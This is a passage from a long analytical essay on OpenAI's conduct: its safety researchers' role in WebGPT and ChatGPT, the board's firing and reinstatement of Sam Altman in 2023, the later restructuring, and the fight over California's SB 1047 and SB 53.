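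Feedback is of little use if the model can't understand it, so some of OpenAI's safety researchers also wanted stronger models. According to Ngo, Amodei justified scaling up OpenAI's language models partly for this reason, and Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported him. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. By 2021 a team under John Schulman was building WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that can look things up should be more honest. Hilton was one of several safety-minded researchers who joined the team. ChatGPT, which a researcher from that period described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", inherited much of WebGPT's code and its question-and-answer format.

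Commenters under Hilton's post argued about WebGPT before ChatGPT existed. One called it among the most harmful things OpenAI had done, partly because it could greatly increase the money to be made from AI. The same commenter had found it easier to predict the actions of people at OpenAI by assuming they wanted to build impressive things, "sometimes with a thin safety veneer on top". Another accused the company's safety researchers of lip service. He offered to withdraw the charge if someone showed that the team had seriously asked whether the project might raise the risk of extinction, and could have cancelled it if the answer was yes. Christiano replied that he had discussed the risks with the team early on and found the arguments for them very weak. He thought better arguments would probably have stopped the project. The critic accepted this and corrected his comment.

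So the WebGPT team may well have passed the persuasion test, but Christiano thought OpenAI itself was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them. A company that wouldn't change course when it was wrong can therefore still employ people who would, as long as their honest conclusions happen to be useful to it.

Christiano has since argued that human feedback wasn't very important to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training a model to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe and offers three pieces of evidence.

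- **InstructGPT.** OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion that had learned only from examples.
- **Bing.** Microsoft's early chatbot, known as Sydney, hadn't had this training, according to Ngo, and produced fairly unhinged replies.
- **DeepMind.** Hassabis, looking back on his own company's chatbot, said that the raw models weren't compelling to talk to and that human feedback was necessary to build a real one.

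None of these is conclusive. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the first comparison probably favours InstructGPT, since OpenAI had trained it to please labellers. Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. But Hassabis was a competitor with no stake in Christiano's reputation, and all three support the same conclusion.

A better defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. A commenter noted in 2022 that Facebook's researchers had published work on a language model with a search engine six months before WebGPT. But even this defence conflicts with Christiano's own view, from the same discussion, that nearly all the acceleration came from building bigger models and from products that brought in money and excitement. A few months later, ChatGPT brought in more money and excitement than any earlier AI product.

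### Which critics were right

Hoffman's 2017 post holds up best. He predicted that a second serious lab would make a race more likely, and he reasoned from what competitors do to one another, without inside information or a theory of Altman's character. He made an important mistake in thinking that OpenAI's research probably had little to do with superintelligence, but his argument survived because he had also worked through the possibility that it did.

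Alexander was right about the race too, but he raised it only as a fear at the end of an essay about something else. OpenAI gave up openness, so his main argument was never tested, and the hard takeoff it rested on hasn't happened in the form he described. Ngo has little patience with Christiano's strategy but agrees that Christiano correctly forecast a much slower takeoff. That gives some support to those who defended OpenAI's gradual approach. It also undermines Alexander's reason for thinking that who controls AI was a minor issue, because he had said this would be the thing to worry about in a slow takeoff.

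The sceptics of 2022 had the best theory of how OpenAI would behave. They were guessing at motives, and at least one guessed wrong about particular researchers, but they were right that a firm that earned money from capable models would keep finding reasons to build them.

Readers now have evidence about motives that no outsider had at the time. Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?", and testified that the mission came first but that the money "definitely mattered". By 2022, OpenAI had spent years explaining that openness could be dangerous. Yet in texts from that year, included in Heath's selection, Sutskever worried that OpenAI's plans for open source didn't go far enough "to really hurt" Stability AI, a rival that gave its models away. Murati replied that rushing out a release just because of Stability was "not in line at all" with her motivations.

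OpenAI looks bad on the direction-of-error test because its positions shifted with its interests. It was open when openness attracted staff and became secretive as its research grew valuable. It warned about surplus chips until it wanted more of them, and it advertised a limit on profits that barely constrained its main investor. But the list is selective, since Musk's lawyers picked out some of this evidence and disillusioned former employees supplied much of the rest. Safety advocates had also asked OpenAI to become less open, so an honest company that listened to them would have become more secretive too. The chip plans are harder to explain away, because no critic of OpenAI had asked for them.

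## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. People have since argued about whether the board lost because it made avoidable mistakes or because it could never have won against people with money at stake.

### A board with one power

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit company that raised its money. The directors' duty was to the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never earn a return. Investors and staff held claims on the company's profits instead of ordinary shares. Several venture capital firms had bought in at a valuation of $29 billion in April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), this gave them a share of the profits but no control.

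In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law, pointed out that OpenAI had moved its original non-profit employees into the company. That left hardly anyone at the non-profit to stand up for it, and gave the people who would have to carry out the board's orders an interest in the company's profits.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a long newsletter about AI, wrote in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) that the board could hire or fire the chief executive and choose its own members, but had almost no other power. Firing a chief executive is disruptive, and one who wants to stay can make it more so. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that, less than two months before the crisis, its author asked the director Helen Toner on stage whether she would really stop the company's work if circumstances required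 it, and she demurred.

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, an AI policy researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy; Adam D'Angelo, who founded the website Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and only Sutskever could plausibly provide it.

### The case against Altman

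Sutskever explained his part under oath in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He kept it from Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

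Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said he didn't check her stories with several of the people they concerned because it hadn't occurred to him. Murati has since confirmed the general complaint, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it outright, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

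Altman also had a grievance against Toner. In October 2023 she and two co-authors had published a paper that compared how AI companies signal their commitment to safety and was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Altman objected that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, and senior staff discussed removing her. Sutskever testified that he had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write the paper, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

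### Five days

On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Brockman, who lost his board seat, quit in protest. Murati became interim chief executive but soon moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

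Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had suggested the merger. He opposed it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Late on Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group there. OpenAI's board replaced Murati with its third choice for the job, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Staff then circulated a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said he "deeply regrets" his actions (Hetzner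 and Ivanova, 2023).

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. D'Angelo remained a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their holdings. A group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times the April valuation. Split equally among current employees, $1 billion would have come to about $1.3 million each, but other investors could sell too, and some employees owned far more than others.

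The buyers hadn't yet sent the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman, and understood that one of the venture firms had helped to draft the staff letter. Thrive was still pursuing the purchase, assuming it could persuade Altman to return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, reported that the sale resumed once he was back.

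Microsoft might have made up some of the loss. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, SemiAnalysis guessed that people who had spent several years at OpenAI would get packages worth more than $10 million. But Wccftech, citing interviews by Business Insider, reported that most of the staff didn't want to work at Microsoft. A former employee called the threat to leave a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign the letter.

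### Could the board have won the staff over?

On one view, the board lost because it handled the firing badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, also found that the old board hadn't expected to destabilise the company. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the firm's findings, the directors had acted without a full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond.

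Mowshowitz thought the board had "utterly failed" to communicate. Even Shear, whom the board had just hired, couldn't get a full explanation and threatened to leave without one. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a LessWrong discussion of the letter, a commenter who worked in finance recalled that when their firm laid off two colleagues, the managers met the rest of the team that day to explain what had happened. The commenter thought OpenAI's employees would naturally ask, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?"

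In *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, Mowshowitz argued that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, so they could have prepared clear statements and asked the executives who had complained to go on the record. He later learned from press reports that they had counted on Murati's support but felt unable to reveal that she was their main source. He noted in *OpenAI #12* that this didn't explain why they couldn't discuss it with her. They might also have waited a few weeks until employees had sold their stock.

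The other view is that no explanation would have been enough. Mowshowitz suspected that, without one shocking act to point to, the directors would have had to list small deceptions, and that people would have judged the list by its weakest item. Toner said in 2024 that employees had heard there were only two options, Altman's return or the destruction of OpenAI. She also said that the stock sale mattered a great deal to them, and that many feared Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics (Gizmodo).

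A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that waiting would have been reckless because Altman, if he had suspected anything, could have got a friendly reporter to turn Toner's paper into a scandal, called an emergency meeting to remove her, and filled the board with allies. Another commenter, under Mowshowitz's post, thought Altman was already in control, because an organisation needs its chief executive more than he needs it when nearly all the staff will leave with him and a big investor will hire them.

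These views are hard to separate because the secrecy that kept Altman from blocking the plan also kept the directors from preparing the staff. How soon the directors explained themselves may have mattered as much as what they said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's stake is worth 100 if OpenAI stays together and nothing if most people leave, while Microsoft offers 60 to anyone who comes. Staying is worth more on average only if the chance of OpenAI staying together is above 60%. On Friday, a good explanation might have kept employees confident that their colleagues would stay. By Monday morning, more than 500 had signed the letter threatening to leave, and the same explanation would have had to restore that confidence despite the signatures. This resembles a bank run, in which even people who trust the bank withdraw their money because they expect everyone else to.

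Employees also gave up much less by signing than by leaving. The letter wasn't binding, and if it worked, their stakes were safe. Refusing to sign was risky because if Altman returned, he could see who hadn't asked for him. One LessWrong user compared this to communist elections in which the Party won 99% of the vote. We can infer from the 97% signing rate that employees could coordinate very effectively, but not how many of them thought Altman was honest.

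### Mowshowitz's power struggle

Mowshowitz saw the affair as "a fight about control of OpenAI, its board, and its direction". In his account, Altman had sought personal control of OpenAI from the beginning and had hired people who would be loyal to him. The attempt to remove Toner threatened to give him control of the board too, so the directors fired him while they still had the votes. Both sides were then willing to destroy OpenAI rather than let the other control it.

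This is conflict theory, but Mowshowitz didn't accuse Altman of bad faith about the mission. He thought Altman understood the dangers of AI better than most people and sincerely believed that his way was best for everyone. Mowshowitz published this within a day of the deal, so at least one prominent rationalist readily recognised a power struggle at a lab.

Some of Mowshowitz's account has held up poorly. He wrote that Altman had started the fight, and a commenter objected that nobody outside could know. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a friendlier board long before Toner's paper appeared, which supports the commenter. Mowshowitz also stressed the directors' wish for a more cautious approach to AI, but WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because they had stopped trusting Altman, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development.

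Mowshowitz didn't trust the investigation. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, he cited a Washington Post report that WilmerHale had given witnesses no confidential way to share information. If Altman retaliated against critics, they had good reason to say little. The firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but also that the board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its powers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors. Mowshowitz had hoped in November that a stronger board might restrain Altman, but he found no sign that any of the three had ever taken an interest in AI safety.

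### The board, the staff and the investors

The persuasion test gives different results for the board, the staff and the investors. The directors come closest to having made an honest mistake. The outside directors held no stake in the company, and they were wrong about how the staff would react. If they had known, they would probably have prepared differently or not fired Altman at all. Sutskever changed sides once he saw the reaction, and later testified that he had felt the company would otherwise be destroyed (CTech). Unlike the outside directors, he had a stake, which was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but he said he hadn't been worried about losing it.

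The directors were suspicious enough of Altman to plan his firing in secret, because they expected him to outmanoeuvre them. But they assumed that hundreds of employees with a pending share sale would accept the decision. If the directors were too charitable to anyone, it was to the employees.

Better information wouldn't have settled everything, though, because the disagreement was at least partly about how much danger would justify destroying a company. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Mowshowitz defended her, arguing that if the only alternative was Altman with full control, someone could reasonably think that letting OpenAI collapse would better serve the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right,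 but didn't think these were extreme enough.

The best evidence about the staff comes from Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, and Sutskever, who had written the memo. They knew more about the complaints than the other signatories did. Both thought Altman had deceived people, but both signed the letter to bring him back, so telling everyone else what they knew might not have changed much. By Monday they could see that the company was falling apart, so their choice doesn't show what a well-informed employee would have done on Friday. But Murati had been trying to rehire Altman before most people signed.

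Mistake theory probably doesn't explain why the investors, including Microsoft and venture capitalists, wanted Altman back, since they could want this without being mistaken about anything. Their financial claims on OpenAI were worth more with Altman than without him, whatever he had told the directors, and the board never accused him of misleading investors. Microsoft mainly wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that Altman would be working with Microsoft wherever he ended up.

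### The exit agreements

Former employees had said little in public about any of this, partly because OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign a secret promise never to disparage it, as journalists revealed in May 2024. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was one former employee who refused to sign. According to a summary cited by a commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), the standard agreement also barred people for life from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors.

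Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. If Altman was telling the truth, he corrected an honest mistake once he learned of it. But the scandal could also put off recruits, so OpenAI's incentives had changed along with Altman's knowledge, and the persuasion test can't separate the effects of the two. Either way, former employees' earlier silence is very weak evidence that they were satisfied with OpenAI.

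### A new structure and a new director

OpenAI then tried to end the non-profit's control of the company. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the legal power to object. Under the structure it adopted that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social purpose as well as profit. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

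On paper, the non-profit still has the power that proved ineffective in 2023, and there is now some outside supervision. But nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and staff and investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on what they can earn. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which values the whole company at about $500 billion, nearly six times its valuation in the 2023 stock sale. A board that defied the shareholders would therefore put far more of their money at risk than in 2023.

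In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. He will observe the company's board but have no vote on it. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In his own statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He had once thought OpenAI fairly likely to ignore good arguments, and he asked the world to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

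Reactions on LessWrong were mixed. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, said the connection had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. The commenter had resigned in protest from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers where Christiano's ideas are influential. They wanted the community to become much better at dealing with adversaries and to work out how AI companies had captured so much of AI safety. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions while others stay independent.

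A third commenter considered technical work at OpenAI unethical but trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if the role went wrong. Another commenter replied that he had presumably signed OpenAI's exit agreement in 2021 and never mentioned it. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and said he had no OpenAI equity. He disputed the legal analysis in the summary the other commenter had cited. The third commenter found his explanation of the long silence reasonable.

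Others asked whether the committee could stop anything. One quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which gives the committee formal authority to halt a release. Another had warned that the company could ignore its governance mechanisms. Since the attorney general is a party to the agreement, OpenAI would now risk a legal fight with the state by ignoring them.

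## The fight over California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's attorney general had a say over OpenAI's structure because a charity controlled the company. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given the same office powers over every large AI developer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The dispute is well documented because companies and politicians set out their positions in letters. The bill also changed substantially two weeks before the final votes, so we can see who changed position along with it.

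### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group; Encode Justice, which teenagers had founded to give young people a voice on AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted California to build a public computing cluster for researchers. Alexander gave the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, and guessed that the bill combined two wish lists as the result of a deal.

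The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

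Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol with any secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and it prohibited them from punishing employees who took their concerns to the state.

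For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Both are small compared with a $500 million disaster, although the attorney general could also sue for damages.

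### Prison, start-ups and open models

The most vocal opponents of SB 1047 were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Wiener (2024) wrote to both on 1 July, accusing them of spreading inaccurate and inflammatory claims.

Y Combinator claimed in a letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did then require developers to certify certain facts to the state under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so nobody could commit it by making a bad forecast. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* was closer to the text, warning that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the regulator could go to jail. In a longer reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) accepted that he was generally correct about perjury, but made a reasonable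 criticism of the drafting that was different from Y Combinator's claim. It argued that executives would still have to swear to vague estimates of risk and would fear prosecution if they left something out, so their lawyers would list every conceivable danger until the list was useless.

The firm's claims about start-ups were weaker. It wrote that even early-stage companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, because several had raised more than that from investors, but that doesn't mean they spent it on a single model. It also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold. But it used the computing power needed to train those models from scratch, whereas the threshold applied to further training of a model that was already covered. Finally, it cited Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, to argue that the bill would soon catch many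 small firms. Under the main threshold, cheaper computing could easily have the opposite effect, because a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill's scope. The argument was stronger for fine-tuning, which at the time had a threshold in operations but no minimum cost.

The third claim was that the bill would destroy open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that its "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. The duty to shut down a model applied only while the developer still controlled it, and Wiener had already amended the bill to make this explicit. Developers of open models had better reason to worry about their duty to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't pose unreasonable risks, since they can't control what strangers do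 with a model after downloading it. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-source AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's aims but feared that it would harm open-source development. Even the final wording left it unclear which modified copies the duty covered. Its definition, read literally, leaves out models fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are presumably the most common kind.

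Wiener also made a mistake in his letter, writing that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The state could act before any harm occurred. This power was one of Anthropic's central objections, and Wiener later narrowed it. Both sides therefore made errors that helped their own case, as one would expect from the direction-of-error test.

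Mowshowitz pointed out in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that the bill's opponents had got the "limited duty exception" removed, though this provision could only have narrowed the bill. He presumed that they hadn't realised what they were doing. If he was right, people with a strong financial interest in a weaker bill had made it stronger by misreading it.

### What the amendments changed

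On 15 August a committee adopted major amendments to the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener had removed the penalty of perjury, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had done so.

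The amendments are close to the persuasion test, since anyone who had opposed the bill because of these provisions should have softened their opposition at least a little. Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, did soften its position. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic (2024) put the new version halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for. Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's requests and thought it had received at least 75% of what it wanted, weighted by importance.

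Most opponents still opposed the bill after it was amended. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, had led a business coalition against it in March. In late August CalChamber wrote that the amendments touched on concerns such as perjury but left the vast majority of the core problems unresolved. SC Media reported that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, called the amendments "window dressing". Two Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), praised the author's "great improvements" but still asked the state Assembly to reject the bill. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla repeated its fears for open source as the bill went to the governor.

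This isn't proof of bad faith, because someone who has six objections and wins on two may reasonably keep opposing a bill. Some of the complaints about the amendments were also fair. An opponent at From the New World wrote that Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division in name only, and Anthropic noted that some of the division's powers had passed to another state agency. CalChamber's 6 September veto request is harder to defend, because it still accused the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" three weeks after the standard became reasonable care. The bill had never demanded guarantees, and Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that even the earlier version said reasonable assurance didn't mean full or practical certainty.

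The two camps settled one factual dispute. Opponents had published a poll with a loaded question, so supporters worked with some opponents to agree on fair wording. According to Alexander, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in the resulting poll. There is no sign that this changed the opponents' position, but companies that expect a law to cost them money have no particular reason to care whether it is popular.

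### What each company stood to lose

Google and Meta both wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint, and their letters can be compared with their interests. Meta complained that the bill would force developers to meet standards that didn't exist and would place unrealistic obligations on open-source providers (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*).

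| Company | Stated position | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, because regulation should be federal | Freedom to change its safety practices; control over what staff tell the state |
| Anthropic | Probably worth passing, once amended | The same, though it wanted rivals to meet similar standards |
| Google | Opposed | The same as OpenAI, plus the cost of checking large cloud customers |
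| Meta | Opposed, especially for its effect on open models | Its practice of releasing models that others can modify |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, especially for its effect on start-ups | Nothing directly, but it held stakes in nearly 100 AI firms |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks resembling the protocol the bill required, as Anthropic noted in its letter, so the main change for them would have been enforcement. Without enforcement, a company could weaken its framework when a competitor got ahead, or describe its tests misleadingly. Wiener made this argument without accusing anyone of lying, writing that voluntary commitments may change "as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures".

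In a four-page letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that national security is the federal government's responsibility, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). He didn't name a provision he would change. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

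Mowshowitz proposed a version of the persuasion test, asking whether OpenAI would support the same duties if Congress passed them and put federal agencies in charge. If not, its stated objection wasn't the real one. He also pointed out that OpenAI was supporting another California bill, AB 3211, which required watermarks on AI-generated content. OpenAI's letter allows for this, since it gives states a role in matters such as deepfakes and reserves weapons risks for the federal government. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced, because both bills would in practice have bound companies across the country. He thought AB 3211 might also help OpenAI, which had developed an effective watermark but held it back because it feared losing customers.

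The bill would have barred developers from using employment terms to stop staff from reporting dangers to the attorney general. Journalists had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements only a few months earlier. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote at length against other parts of the bill but said little about this provision, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They may have had no objection, or they may have thought raising one would look bad.

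Explaining positions on the bill by self-interest doesn't tell us much, because the explanation works equally well for supporters and opponents. Anthropic's support could have been a way to impose costs on less careful competitors. Elon Musk backed the bill although it would have covered his own company, xAI, but a cynic could point out that it would also have covered OpenAI, which he was suing. According to Lovely, more than a hundred people working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support is more informative, because many of them probably owned shares in the companies it would have restricted.

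### Objections from people with less at stake

Fortune (2024) listed the famous researchers Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun among the opponents. LeCun was then Meta's chief scientist, and Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with money from a16z, which her article didn't mention. These ties make it harder to treat LeCun and Li as neutral experts, though they don't make their arguments wrong.

Lofgren and Eshoo based their case on evidence. They argued that researchers still disagreed about basic definitions in AI safety and hadn't developed the tests and standards the law would rely on. They cited testimony to Congress by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, which in their view contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Bender is a well-known critic of AI companies, so her doubts are hard to attribute to sympathy for them. Lofgren and Eshoo also thought controlling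 the physical materials for weapons would be more effective. If California restricted a dangerous open model, Californians could still download it if somebody released it in another state.

Anthropic agreed that the science was immature, but Amodei argued that because nobody yet knew the best safety practices, the law should make companies responsible for results and let them work out the methods. He expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years, which was too soon to wait for settled standards. In Alexander's terms, this was a disagreement between hard mistake theorists, since both sides accepted that the evidence was incomplete and differed over whether to legislate before it improved.

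Others objected on principle. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Lovely considered a good-faith critic, disliked making developers liable for crimes that other people commit with their models. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball also complained that unelected bureaucrats would set "nebulous" guidelines. Better data about AI wouldn't settle how much blame a toolmaker deserves for someone else's crime.

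The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that people had wrongly cast the fight as a tradeoff between innovation and regulation, since innovation and safety both serve human welfare. That may be true for California as a whole, but an individual investor could still lose money on a law that made everyone else better off.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions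 of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Alexander thought that nobody really held the first of these views. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave small models alone, and supporters had gladly given them. One of his sources thought, more generously, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. But rules on use would do little against bioterrorism, one of the dangers the bill was meant to address, because terrorists wouldn't comply with them.

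Alexander preferred to explain the veto by political debts. Ron Conway, a technology investor and one of Newsom's biggest donors, had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall vote in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander didn't show that this debt led to the veto, and he admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. He thought his side had lost because its opponents had spent decades building political influence. In his later essay against conflict theory, he made an exception for people powerful enough to tip a coalition alone, which might include a governor's biggest donors.

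Newsom's later decisions are a better guide to his reasons than either man's account. After the veto he appointed a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a new bill by Wiener, SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applied most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Newsom had really objected to singling out the largest models, he should have disliked SB 53 even more. His demand for evidence fits his decisions rather better. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. But it also called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, so Newsom may instead have been waiting for a bill the industry would accept.

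### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects whistleblowers and starts planning for a public computing cluster. It doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown capability. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas fines under SB 1047 would have grown with the cost of training. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as turning the labs' voluntary commitments into law.

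Companies helped shape SB 53. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet (San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Anthropic was also the first large AI company to endorse the bill (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed even this version, and OpenAI signalled its opposition to California's approach without naming the bill (Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*). Wiener had by then dropped most of what the industry attacked in 2024, which suggests that the companies still opposed had objected to more than the details of SB 1047.

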